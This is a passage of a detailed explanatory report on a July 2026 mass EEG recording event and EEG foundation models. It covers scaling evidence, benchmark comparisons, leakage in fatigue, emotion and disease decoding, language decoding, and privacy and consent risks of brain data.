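The eight channels are again an assumption. *EEGDash Corpus* (Shahi, Aristimunha and Delorme, 2026) estimates that REVE's training data contain about 7.9 billion patches. Matching that number would take about 250 sessions instead of 61. But patches from neighbouring electrodes share much of their content, so matching the amount of useful information would probably take somewhere between 61 and 250 sessions.

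The July format compares best on the number of people. Twenty-five sessions with new volunteers each time would pass REVE's total of 24,274.

### Does more data help?

Training a model on more brain recordings makes it more accurate, though with diminishing returns. *CSBrain* (2025) compares versions of one model trained on between 10 and 9,000 hours of recordings. Accuracy rose steadily, especially between 500 and 5,000 hours, and then began to level off.

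Pan and colleagues went further and tested their models on 23 tasks. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage correct in each category so that common categories don't dominate. Their smallest model, with 5.8 million weights, scored 56.4 per cent after training on about 16,000 hours of Molecule but 55.3 per cent after training on all 79,910. A model eight times as large did about equally well with half or all of a 49,628-hour collection called Atom. From twelve such results they estimated the best number of hours for a model with P weights:

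H ≈ 22,100 × (P ÷ 5.8 million)^0.292

The formula gives a best amount of about 40,000 hours for the larger model. If it also held for their 369-million-weight model, the best amount would be about 74,000 hours, but they fitted it to only two model sizes.

Some of the apparent harm from extra data may come from extra training. Each model went through its data 50 times, so a larger collection also meant more training steps. One model's score fell from 59.05 to 57.07 per cent late in training, even though its pretraining loss was still going down.

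Variety in the training data seems to matter more than hours of recording. The smallest model scored 54.5 per cent when trained on about 5,000 hours sampled from Atom's 521 datasets, but 52.9 per cent when trained on 25,067 hours from nine datasets. A single hospital archive supplied 94 per cent of those 25,067 hours. The two training runs used different settings, which may explain some of the gap, but a larger model showed the same pattern.

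Shahi and colleagues found something similar when they retrained REVE on the 14,075 hours of its data that anyone may redistribute. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the retrained model averaged 0.331 across seven tasks with frozen weights, compared with 0.333 for the original and 0.200 for an untrained network. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.273, compared with a published 0.325 for the original. The original scored only 0.301 when they tested it themselves, so nearly half of that gap came from the scoring procedure.

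That corpus combines 77 datasets, but one memory study of only 364 people supplied 65 per cent of its hours. Many recordings of one activity can evidently be useful for training, at least when combined with other datasets.

Whether to record more people or record each person for longer depends on the task. Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, trained five networks on four labelled datasets and tested them on people left out of the training. They described the error as

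L = A(T ÷ T₀)^−α + B(S ÷ S₀)^−β + L∞

where T is the number of recording segments per person, S is the number of people, T₀ and S₀ are typical values of each, and L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the error falls. When REVE learned to detect abnormal EEGs in one of the clinical datasets, α was 0.01 and β was 0.32. Doubling the recording time per person would therefore shrink the first term by less than 1 per cent, while doubling the number of people would shrink the second by 20 per cent. For sleep stages, most of the networks gained more from longer recordings.

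They recommend recruiting more people once each has contributed about two minutes of data for imagined movement, four minutes for detecting abnormal EEGs, or a full night for sleep stages. But when they held the total amount of data fixed for one network, the number of people it came from usually made little difference.

By these figures, recording a thousand people doing one activity for an hour could be a poor use of their time. Recording ten activities for six minutes each would take just as long and produce a more varied dataset. The figures also come from labelled data, and coverage of the July recording doesn't mention labels.

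The most encouraging evidence for training on large groups comes from language decoding. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) found that accuracy kept rising as more people's EEG and MEG recordings were added to the training data. The increase was roughly logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the amount of data by about the same factor.

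### Competition from small networks

Pretraining on thousands of hours of recordings is worthwhile only if the resulting model beats a small network that learns one task from labelled examples alone. REVE did so in its own tests, averaging 71.5 per cent on nine tasks, compared with 61.6 per cent for the best of seven smaller networks. However, El Ouahidi and colleagues took the smaller networks' scores from earlier publications, so the comparison depends partly on how carefully other people had trained them.

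In their own comparison, Pan and colleagues tested pretrained models against the better of two small networks, EEGNet and EEGConformer, on each of 23 tasks. The original LaBraM won on 10 tasks, REVE won on 12, and two of the team's new models each won on 16. This is progress, but the new models still failed to beat the small networks on about 30 per cent of tasks. The paper's headline score of 59.05 per cent, 3.6 points above REVE, comes from the stage of training that happened to score best. Among models at the end of training, the lead was 2.6 points.

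Results from independent benchmarks are similar. In *NeuralBench* (2026), which covers 36 tasks, foundation models ranked highest, but the network CTNet also did well with 150,000 weights, compared with REVE's 69 million. Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues (2025) compared models on 11 kinds of diagnosis in *EEG-Bench* and found that simpler ones were often competitive, particularly when the patients or equipment differed from those in training.

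In sleep research, too, labels can matter more than the amount of data. Dei Rossi, Fiorillo and colleagues (2026), in *On Sleep-Wake Disorder Identification from Polysomnographic Representations*, compared large models on 7,906 recordings from a registry that none of the models had been trained on. Models trained on labelled sleep stages identified sleep disorders better overall than models trained without labels, and they needed less data to adapt.

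Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026), in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, are the most sceptical. They compared 23 pretrained models with untrained copies of the same networks on 34 datasets, keeping the weights frozen in every test. They scored the models using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Untrained copy | Pretrained model | EEGNet, trained on the task |
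|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Imagined movement | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Brief responses to events | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

Pretraining clearly helped with sleep and also helped with clinical recordings, but it did almost nothing for imagined movement and brief responses. When the classifiers also received measurements that analysts have used for decades, such as the strength of each rhythm, the average benefit of pretraining fell from 0.070 to 0.002.

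The pretrained models were at a disadvantage against EEGNet because their weights were frozen, while all of EEGNet's could be trained. But when Maye-Lasserre and colleagues fine-tuned both REVE and an untrained copy of it, the two improved by about as much, and the fine-tuned REVE still did no better than EEGNet on imagined movement or brief responses. This conflicts with REVE's published results, in which it beat EEGNet on both tests of imagined movement. The two groups prepared the data and trained the networks differently, and no one has settled which comparison is fairer.

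In another experiment directly relevant to the July demonstration, they scrambled EEG recordings in a way that kept the strength of every rhythm and the relations between channels but destroyed the shape of the waves and the timing of events. A small version of REVE pretrained on the scrambled recordings reached a κ of 0.349 on real EEG, about the same as the 0.347 of one pretrained on the originals. But EEGNet could no longer detect brief responses at all in scrambled data. Some tasks need the information in millisecond timing, but the usual kind of pretraining seems to make little use of it.

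### What one shared event adds

A thousand people at one event differ in age, hair, head shape and the strength of their brain rhythms, and a model needs to work across all these differences. But they do much the same thing, so the recordings add little variety of activity. Adding the session to Shahi and colleagues' corpus would increase its number of people by 14 per cent and its hours by 7 per cent but, assuming eight channels, its patches by only about 0.5 per cent.

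Ordinary reconstruction also ignores that people saw the same thing together. The loss L adds up errors patch by patch, and no term compares one person with another.

Contrastive learning can make use of the fact that everyone was recorded during the same event. SleepFM uses this method to train a network to give similar representations to brain, heart and breathing signals from the same sleeper at the same moment. The trained model picked out the matching clip from 90,000 candidates 48 per cent of the time. *Stanford Sleep Bench* (2025) compared pretraining methods on 163,000 hours of sleep recordings and found that contrastive learning was the best for predicting disease and death.

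With an audience, the matching clips would come from two people watching the same scene. Let aᵢ be the network's description of Anna's EEG during scene i, and bₖ its description of Ben's during scene k. The loss for scene i is

ℓᵢ = −log [exp(sim(aᵢ, bᵢ) ÷ τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(sim(aᵢ, bₖ) ÷ τ)]

where sim measures how alike two descriptions are and τ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct scene. With ten scenes and no idea which is right, the probability is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. If the network gives the correct scene a probability of 0.5, the loss falls to 0.7.

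To do well, the network has to find whatever Anna's and Ben's recordings have in common, including any shared artefacts. Pairing someone in Beijing with someone in Guangdong would remove noise from a shared room, but not simultaneous blinks. The method also trains the network to discard whatever differs between two viewers, which could include the drowsiness that a driver-warning system needs to detect.

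A shared response model does something similar with simpler mathematics. Researchers first developed it for functional MRI. It describes person j's recording as

Xⱼ ≈ WⱼS

where Xⱼ is a table of that person's channels over time, S holds a few response signals common to everyone, and Wⱼ specifies how strongly each of those signals appears at each of the person's electrodes. The software starts with rough guesses for Wⱼ, estimates S by averaging over people, uses S to improve each Wⱼ, and repeats until the results stop changing.

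With eight channels and three shared signals, Wⱼ has only 24 numbers. Software could estimate a new user's Wⱼ from a few minutes of EEG recorded while that person watches the same film. A classifier trained on the shared signals of a thousand earlier viewers might then work for the new user without new labels. This would be a good use of data like the July recording, provided the shared signals contain the information the classifier needs.

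Neither method needs people to watch at the same time. The Healthy Brain Network, a study of children and adolescents in New York, has recorded participants one by one as they rested, performed tasks and watched the same short films. The portion included in Shahi and colleagues' corpus covers 2,192 people and about 1,700 hours, with 129 channels. It has more people, more hours and probably many more electrodes than the July recording, and the data are public.

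The EEG Foundation Challenge, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference on AI, was based on these recordings. Entrants had to predict how fast participants responded in a visual task, partly by using data from other tasks, and to predict a mental-health score for people who were not in the training data. The July recordings could support a similar competition only if NeuroDance had also collected behavioural data or questionnaires from its participants.

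Recordings from live events may still be useful for training. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), which covers 58 tasks, found that responses to natural stimuli such as films and speech were among the hardest for current models to decode. More recordings of that kind might help, or the responses might be too faint in EEG. NeuroDance could test whether the July recordings help by pretraining one model on an existing corpus plus those recordings, and another on the same corpus plus an equal number of hours of EEG from elsewhere. If both models did equally well on new people, the shared event would have added no extra benefit.

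### Brain signals alongside text and images

CCTV claimed that AI could learn from neural signals as well as from text, pictures and video. This could mean that models can take brain signals as input, as existing models that detect fatigue from EEG do, with varying accuracy. It could also mean that brain recordings could teach a general AI system something it can't learn from what people write and film, which is a much larger claim.

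People write text to communicate, so almost every word carries some meaning. EEG mixes the brain's response to a sentence with everything else the brain and muscles are doing, and an unlabeled recording doesn't show what the person was reading. More data is unlikely to make up for this soon. The largest language models train on trillions of pieces of text, while REVE's billions of patches already come from most of the well-known public EEG archives.

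Connecting EEG to a language model has not solved the problem either. Pan and colleagues attached their frozen EEG models to Qwen3, a family of language models, and trained the combination on all 23 tasks at once. The best version reached 50.5 per cent, lower than their models achieved with fine-tuning on each task separately. The Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights beat the one with 0.6 billion for only two of the ten EEG models. Pan and colleagues suspect that too much information was lost when they averaged the channels before passing the EEG to the language model.

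Robotics offers a more concrete use. The day before NeuroDance's launch, eWeek's *BrainCo Unveils EEG Platform That Lets Users Control Robots With Brain Signals* (2026) described a system for collecting robot training data. The system combines recordings of robots at work, human demonstrations and simulations with EEG from the person giving the demonstration. BrainCo hopes the EEG will capture what the person intended as well as the movement.

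Suppose someone is showing a robot how to clear a table and reaches for the wrong cup. People's brains usually respond to their own mistakes within about half a second, so EEG could mark that moment as one for the robot not to copy. A camera would show the mistake just as well if the cup fell, so EEG would be more useful when the person notices the mistake and corrects it too smoothly for a camera to detect. But the brain's response is small and might not be detectable in a single demonstration, especially while the arm is moving.

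BrainCo also showed a person using EEG to make a robotic arm pick up an apple, and said the whole process took less than 200 milliseconds. Tests of imagined movement usually give a model three or four seconds of EEG for each decision, so the figure probably leaves out the time to collect the signal. eWeek notes that the company has not released detailed performance data across different users and conditions.

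A fair test of whether EEG improves training would use three robots and one set of demonstrations. The first robot would learn from video and movement data alone, the second would also get the EEG recorded during each demonstration, and the third would get EEG from the wrong demonstrations instead. The EEG would have helped only if the second robot cleared tables better than both of the others.

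## Reading fatigue, attention, emotion and illness from EEG

快科技 predicts uses for recordings like July's that range from driver-fatigue warnings to brain-controlled aids, and these differ in difficulty. A system that detects a broad state, such as fatigue, has only a few possible answers. A brain-controlled wheelchair chooses from a short list of prepared commands. Reading free thought, which is not among the uses 快科技 lists, is much harder because the answer could be any sentence.

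### Recognising the person instead of the illness

A driver-warning headset has to work for people whose EEG was not in the training data. Researchers check this with a subject-independent test, training the model on one group of people and testing it on another. But many published accuracies come from an easier test, in which researchers cut every recording into segments of a few seconds and randomly assign each segment to training or testing.

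Suppose Anna has Parkinson's disease and 80 per cent of her segments go into the training set, labelled "Parkinson's". Her skull, her alpha rhythm and the fit of her electrodes make her EEG distinctive. A model can match her other segments to the ones it trained on and label them correctly without learning anything about the disease. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues drew attention to this problem in medical research in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024). The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) calls the random-segment test "fundamentally flawed" for clinical uses.

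In *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, Aggul (2026) ran both tests on the same two datasets. One came from 121 children, 61 with ADHD, who counted cartoon characters on a screen. The other came from 149 adults, 100 with Parkinson's disease, who rested with their eyes open. Aggul used 18 electrodes and described each two-second segment with 252 numbers, mostly the strength of five brain rhythms at each electrode. The scores are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 50 per cent.

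| | Random segments | New people | Best of four neural networks, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 95.6% | 61.0% | 73.2% |
| Parkinson's disease | 92.0% | 56.2% | 63.8% |

The first two columns show how well a simpler classifier did on single segments, and the last shows how well the networks classified each person. The random test was even easier because the segments overlapped. Each segment shared its first second with the one before and its last second with the one after. With 80 per cent of segments in the training set, about 64 per cent of test segments had both neighbours there (0.8 × 0.8), and those two neighbours together contained every reading in the test segment.

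Ordinary accuracy can hide the failure. On new people, the simpler Parkinson's classifier labelled about 68 per cent of segments correctly, but a program that always answered "Parkinson's" would have scored about 67 per cent, because two-thirds of the participants had the disease.

Leakage also occurs within one person's recording. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that segments close together in time share slow drifts and changes in electrode contact, and recommends keeping whole sessions or blocks together when dividing the data.

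### Fatigue and attention

As people become drowsy, their alpha rhythm and the slower theta rhythm (4 to 8 cycles per second) usually grow stronger. Older systems measure these rhythms directly. In *DeltaGateNet*, Yip, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead gave a neural network the change from each voltage reading to the next, separating rises from falls.

Researchers tested a neural network on EEG from 23 people who had each driven a simulator for about two hours wearing 17 electrodes. The network classified each eight-second segment as alert, semi-fatigued or fatigued. It was right 81.9 per cent of the time when it had trained on other segments from the same driver, but only 55.6 per cent for drivers it had not trained on. Always giving the most common answer would score about 44 per cent. The foundation model LaBraM scored 43.2 per cent on new drivers even after fine-tuning.

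A second dataset comes closer to measuring attention. Eleven people, each wearing 30 electrodes, tried to keep a simulated car in its lane while it drifted at unpredictable moments. The network used the three seconds of EEG before each drift to predict whether the driver would react slowly or normally. It scored 96.8 per cent on known drivers and 83.2 per cent on new ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

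An accuracy of 83 per cent is good for EEG from people the system wasn't trained on, but a warning system makes decisions so often that errors add up. If this one classified the driver every three seconds and was wrong equally often about alert and drowsy drivers, an alert driver would get about 200 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several results to agree would reduce the number, but it would help less with drivers whose normal EEG looks drowsy, because the system would keep making the same error.

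The fatigue labels in the first dataset came from eye-tracking glasses, which measured how far the drivers' eyelids had closed. A dashboard camera can measure that without a headset, so an EEG headset would have to detect fatigue earlier or more reliably to be worth wearing. Detecting fatigue may also be harder on real roads than in simulators. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) compared several datasets, all from simulated settings, and found that physiological signals differed with the cause of the drowsiness. A model trained on bored drivers might miss drowsiness in a driver who had slept badly.

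*Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China* (Chen, Qing and colleagues, 2026) lists five BCI products that China's medical regulator had approved by June 2026. None is for detecting fatigue, inattention or emotion, or for screening. Companies can still sell such headsets to consumers. They must label non-medical BCI products "not for medical purposes" and may not claim medical effects, under guidelines that the regulator issued on 30 June (Wang, 2026, *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices*).

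### Emotion

Emotion researchers usually show people film clips and give each clip a label, such as "joy" or "fear", so someone bored by a comedy is still recorded as amused. A model can also predict the labels correctly by recognising which clip a person is watching, without measuring their emotion. Testing the model on new people doesn't reveal this if they watch the same clips.

Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, examined three published methods that train a network to find what viewers of the same clip have in common. Their largest dataset covered 123 people, each with 30 scalp electrodes. The most accurate method, DAEST, distinguished positive from negative clips with 81.8 per cent accuracy on new people, but only 61.0 per cent when the clips were also new. Guessing would give 50 per cent. From the network's output,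 a simple classifier could identify which of 24 clips someone was watching with 59 per cent accuracy, about fourteen times the chance rate.

Even the score of 61.0 per cent overstates how well DAEST recognises emotion. Xu and Plataniotis repeated the training with scrambled labels, which contain no information about emotion, and DAEST still scored 60.1 per cent on new people and clips. During training, the software keeps the version of the model that scores best on the test data, and that selection alone raises the score. A second method did slightly worse with the true labels than with scrambled ones.

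The third method, MSHCL, held up better, scoring 74.0 per cent with true labels and 58.4 per cent with scrambled ones. So EEG may well contain some general sign of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. But part of each network had already trained on every clip, including the test clips, so 74.0 per cent could be too high as well.

If NeuroDance labelled the most dramatic minutes of its launch event "excited", a model could learn the brain's response to the music and lighting in those minutes rather than excitement. It would then appear to recognise excitement in every audience member it had not been trained on, but might fail at the next launch.

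### Screening for disease

Hospitals have long used EEG to help diagnose epilepsy, usually in patients who already have symptoms. In screening, most people tested don't have the disease, so false alarms are a much bigger problem. The share of positive results that are correct depends on sensitivity (the share of ill people who test positive), specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) and prevalence (the share of people tested who are ill).

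Suppose a headset has 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and 2 per cent of people have the disease. Out of 10,000 people, 200 are ill, and the headset detects 180 of them. It also gives a false alarm for 980 of the 9,800 healthy people. The share of positive results that are correct is

180 ÷ (180 + 980) ≈ 0.16

or about 16 per cent. In a clinic where 30 per cent of patients have the disease, the same headset's positive results would be right 79 per cent of the time. Raising the specificity to 99 per cent would bring the screening figure up to 65 per cent, whereas even perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 17.

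Current accuracy on new people is far below 90 per cent. If sensitivity and specificity were both 63.8 per cent, the best balanced accuracy Aggul obtained for Parkinson's disease, only about 3.5 per cent of positive results would be correct, which is little better than picking people at random. The patients in that dataset had already been diagnosed, and detecting the disease before symptoms appear is probably harder.

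Recording more people could make such estimates more precise. The plausible range for that Parkinson's score was wide, from about 55 to 72 per cent, because the 17,056 segments of EEG came from only 149 people. But a thousand people from the general public would include only about 20 with a disease that affects 2 per cent of the population. To test early screening, researchers would have to follow a much larger group for years and see who became ill.

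### A 90-second test for depression

The Hangzhou company 皓世天辉 already sells an EEG machine for mood screening. 杨 (2026), in *杭州造出会“读脑术”的脑机，90秒，读懂你的情绪，已在多地头部医院“持证上岗*, described trying it at the company. The reporter put on a headband and two gel electrodes behind the ears, closed their eyes and listened to traffic, a crying baby and laughter. After 90 seconds, the screen showed a depression score of 48.65 and an anxiety score of 49.70, both "normal".

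The machine has held a Class II medical certificate since November 2025. Chen Hao, the company's chairman, described it as the country's only BCI certificate for assisting the diagnosis of mental illness. The certificate covers a "digital EEG machine" that provides "information support" to medical institutions diagnosing and treating psychological conditions. That means giving doctors something to consider alongside other evidence, which is a weaker claim than being able to tell who is depressed. The machine is not among the five BCI products that Chen and colleagues list. The June guidelines require a BCI medical device to decode brain signals in real time and let the patient and an external device interact. A machine that only records and scores would not qualify. The ND1000, despite its reported certificate, would not qualify either if it is used only as a sleep monitor.

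Chen Hao also said that signals from the front of the brain are enough to reveal the whole brain's emotional state. That would be convenient, because the forehead has no hair to get in the way. But forehead electrodes also pick up eye movements strongly, and the reporter noticed their eyes moving as the sounds changed. The scores could therefore partly reflect eye movements.

杨's article gives no sensitivity, specificity or comparison with a psychiatrist's diagnosis. The company says it has data from more than 100,000 tests in hospitals, schools and the justice system. If doctors independently assessed even a few thousand of those people, the company could publish all three. Interest in small devices of this kind extends beyond one company, and the China Inspection and Testing Society's *Technical specifications of portable Three-Lead EEG device for monitoring depression status* (2024) sets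 out a standard for them.

### Choosing among commands

Brain-controlled aids are easier to build in one respect, because each user can calibrate their own before using it, although skipping that step would save time. A Tsinghua University team told 财联社 that it was training AI on large amounts of data so that its wheelchair would need less calibration. Recordings from many people could help, provided they include people trying to give commands.

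The wheelchair was at a national BCI contest in September 2026, along with about 250 other projects. Zhou Daoming, one of the judges, said that most entries used flickering targets. As in the SignBrain test with flickering letters, the rhythm in the visual cortex shows which target someone is looking at, not their wish to go somewhere. People with advanced motor neurone disease can often still move their eyes, so such a system could help them get a drink or call a nurse. But a camera that tracks their gaze might do the same, and a fair trial would compare the two.

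The other common method is to imagine a movement. Imagining making a fist usually weakens the rhythms over the part of the cortex that controls that hand, and the system looks for this change. This method doesn't need a flickering screen, but the signal is much harder to detect. At the contest, robot dogs ran off their course and drones flew into the safety nets. Zhou thought mature, reliable aids were still five to ten years away.

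Stroke rehabilitation demands less precision. China Daily described a stroke patient in a Tianjin hospital training with a system like the one the Beijing News reporter tried, which stimulates the arm when the user imagines making a fist. The system only has to detect that she is trying, so that the arm moves as she makes the effort, and a missed attempt does little harm. According to Chen and colleagues, a meta-analysis of eight randomised trials with 235 participants found that this kind of training improved arm function more than the control treatments did. The trials were small and differed in what they measured, so the certainty of the evidence is low to moderate.

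Chen and colleagues counted 134 clinical trials of BCIs in the Chinese registry up to June 2026, of which 106 used non-invasive systems and 87 were for stroke. Only 12 were for psychiatric and behavioural conditions, five were for cognitive impairment and three were for neurodegenerative disease. The approved products are distributed similarly.

| Approved | Company | Sensors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
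| 2019 | Haitian Intelligence | EEG | arm and leg training after stroke |
| 2023 | Siyi Intelligence | EEG | finger training after stroke or spinal cord injury |
| 2025 | Yunnao Medical | EEG | movement training after stroke |
| 2025 | Rishena | electrodes deep in the brain | Parkinson's disease |
| 2026 | Neuracle | electrodes outside the dura | grasping after spinal cord injury |

The count leaves out studies of healthy people, so it would miss most research on tired drivers. Registration also shows only that researchers planned a trial, not that the treatment worked. Still, the three approved EEG systems are all for retraining movement, and none has reading a mental state as its purpose.

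### Reading language

The best non-invasive results for language come from MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields, usually with a scanner in a shielded room. Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes sentences as people type them. For its first version, healthy volunteers typed memorised sentences, according to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives a character error rate of 29 per cent with MEG and 65 per cent with EEG, across 35 people. In the preprint, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), even the best EEG participant had an error rate of 61 per cent.

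Meta announced a second version in June 2026. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) reports an average word error rate of 39 per cent for nine people, each of whom had typed for ten hours in an MEG scanner. Typing involves moving the fingers, so the system can draw on signals for movement as well as language. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out that the intended users can't type, and says the system does not work in real time. Meta's abstract describes the recordings as "real-time", but this may refer only to how the scanner collects them.

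Decoding heard speech has also produced high scores, some of which depend little on brain activity. In *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested systems that shortlist ten words from fifty. The correct word made the list 63.7 per cent of the time with real brain recordings and 63.2 per cent with random noise, against about 20 per cent by chance. The systems received a three-second window for each word, positioned by the word's true starting time, so they could use the overlap between neighbouring windows to infer how long each word lasted and tell long words from short ones.

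A practical system would not know when each word began. When Zhang and colleagues removed the timing clues, decoding from real recordings worked little better than decoding from noise on the EEG dataset and one of two MEG datasets, and only slightly better on the other. For whole sentences, real recordings had no consistent advantage over noise. Single sounds are also hard to decode. *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) describes a test on 16 people in which a model had to identify which of five vowels a new listener had heard. According to the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), the best score was 21.5 per cent, where guessing gives 20.

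Inner speech is closer to what people usually mean by thought, but it makes no sound to align with the recording. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) cites a silent-reading experiment that reached 30 to 40 per cent accuracy, where chance was 20 per cent. The useful signal came mainly from the visual cortex about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, so the model was probably detecting what the word looked like. Fluent output doesn't prove that decoding worked, because a language model can supply likely words by itself. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model helped more with imagined speech than with heard speech, because the evidence from the brain was weaker for imagined speech.

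The best reason to expect improvement is an experiment, also described in *Decoding silent reading*, that recorded 175 hours of EEG from one person reading aloud. The model picked the correct speech segment out of 512 candidates 48.5 per cent of the time, and accuracy was still rising as the researchers added data. Muscle activity from moving the jaw and tongue may have contributed to this accuracy. NeuroDance would need 175 one-hour sessions with the same thousand volunteers to collect as much data from each person.

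## Consent, privacy and the rules for brain data

An EEG recording made to train an AI model also contains patterns specific to the person who wore the headset. Researchers can often match two recordings of the same person without knowing who it is, so deleting the names from a dataset like the July one may not make it anonymous. China's privacy rules, like most others, exempt only anonymous data, so they may still apply after the names are deleted.

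### Recognising a person from EEG

*A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2010 experiment that identified 102 people from their EEG with 98.96 per cent accuracy while they imagined speaking. *Bridging Privacy and Utility* (2025) cites a later model that scored over 95 per cent among 109 people. But if all of a person's EEG comes from one sitting, the fit of the cap can identify them, so recordings from different days are a fairer test.

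Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, used two EEG sessions from each of 54 people who imagined moving their hands. Their best software, trained on the first session, matched 90.8 per cent of the trials in the second to the right person, compared with 1.85 per cent by guessing.

In *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025), Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe studied longer gaps between recordings, using 6,007 sessions from 345 people. They trained a network on 230 people and tested it on 100 others, usually with one second of EEG at a time. Their main measure was the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to reject the right person as often as it accepts a stranger. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The rate was 6.7 per cent when the sessions were a day apart and 14.3 per cent after a year.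 A small MEG study, *Identifying individuals from their brain natural frequency fingerprints*, matched 20 of 27 people across sessions up to 1,696 days apart.

A headset with few electrodes gives little protection. When Fallahi and colleagues kept only the electrode positions of a 14-channel consumer headset, the average error rose from 10.3 to 13.4 per cent, and with four channels it was 18.2 per cent. They did not test actual consumer headsets, whose poorer contacts might raise the error further.

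These rates apply to checking whether someone is who they claim to be, and searching a crowd is harder. Suppose someone has a named recording of Anna and wants to find her among a thousand July files. With a 10 per cent error rate, about 100 of the other 999 people would also match. A stricter setting that accepts one stranger in a thousand would give about one false match, but with four seconds of EEG the system would miss Anna about half the time. With two earlier sessions to compare and 16 seconds of new EEG, Fallahi and colleagues missed the right person 16 per cent of the time.

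How easily people can be identified from their EEG may also depend on what they do during the recording. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026), equal error rates ranged from about 7 per cent for imagined movement to 49 per cent for one set of resting recordings. The datasets also differed in equipment, and the classifier was simple, so rest can't be relied on to hide someone's identity.

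### Why removing names may not be enough

Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, distinguish singling someone out, which means recognising that two recordings come from the same person, from re-identification, which means attaching a name. The experts rated raw EEG 3 out of 5 for singling out and 2 for re-identification. For the strength of a person's brain rhythms, the ratings were 4 and 2.5. They argue that singling someone out rarely leads to a name because hardly any public databases link brain recordings to named people.

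That protection weakens as named recordings accumulate. If a July participant later bought an ND8 and registered it, NeuroDance could compare the new recordings with the old ones. Pooling data creates more opportunities for such comparisons. Wang Xiaohan (2026) reported in *China to build national BCI data center to speed up innovation* that preparations began in December for a centre in Shanghai that will combine clinical and research data and offer foundation-model training to the industry. If the same person appears in both a hospital's files and a company's, a match could add a diagnosis to a nameless recording.

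The details stored with the EEG can be more revealing than the EEG itself. If each July file gave one of two places, one of two sexes, one of 40 ages and one of 20 occupations, there would be 3,200 possible combinations for a thousand people. If people were spread evenly across them, about 73 per cent would have a combination that nobody else shared. Real ages and jobs cluster, which lowers the figure, but adding a seat number would raise it to 100 per cent. A colleague who knew where a participant sat could then find that person's file without analysing any EEG.

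Software can remove some of the signature. Muhaimin and Nagarajan's method adjusts each person's recordings so that the typical relations between channels, and how those relations vary, match the group's. In the 54-person dataset, this cut the best trial-by-trial identification from 90.8 to 9.9 per cent, while accuracy in decoding imagined movement fell by 2.1 points. When they pooled a person's trials, identification was within two points of chance. But they tested only five kinds of attack. The method also keeps only frequencies from 8 to 30 hertz, so it would discard the slow delta rhythms that showed the clearest similarity between audience members in the live dance study.

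### What else a recording reveals

An EEG model's output can identify people even when the model was built for another purpose. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) tested a network on emotion recordings from 15 people. A simple classifier identified the person from the network's output 48 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent by chance, even in a session it had not trained on.

EEG can also show some signs of illness, such as epileptic discharges, but it is much less reliable for screening strangers for depression or early Parkinson's disease. Nobody has shown that EEG from a seated audience reveals private thoughts.

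A person who controls what the wearer sees can learn more. Muhaimin and Nagarajan cite a 2012 study that inferred credentials and personal associations from BCI signals. An attacker can, for example, show someone a series of bank logos and look for the larger brain response that a familiar one tends to produce. This only requires a good record of which picture appeared when. The organisers of a launch event choose what the audience sees, so they could in principle do the same, though there is no sign that NeuroDance did.

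Recordings can also be reanalyzed with methods that didn't exist when people consented. An hour of EEG that reveals little beyond identity in 2026 might reveal a disease risk in 2036, and participants can't change the brain patterns that identify them as they would change a password.

### One person's data

Press coverage from July to November 2026 does not mention a consent form, an ethics committee's approval or a data policy for the NeuroAI platform. NeuroDance may have had all three. The commentary on 中金在线 raises questions in general terms about whether consent is clear, whether the collection is necessary, whether people can understand what the algorithms are for, and whether they can safely withdraw their data.

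Meaningful consent is hard to get at a public event. People queuing for headsets are unlikely to read a long form carefully, and an employee or student may find it awkward to refuse in front of a manager or teacher. The form would have to list taking part in the demonstration, keeping the EEG afterwards and using it to train commercial models as separate choices, because someone might reasonably accept the first and refuse the others.

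A recording could move from the headset to NeuroDance's servers and then to other organisations. The commentary treats the platform's data as an asset whose value depends on long-term circulation and reuse. There are no reports that NeuroDance has sold or shared the July recordings. But Li Yang plans to expand from data collection into emotion recognition, so the purpose of the recordings could change after they are collected.

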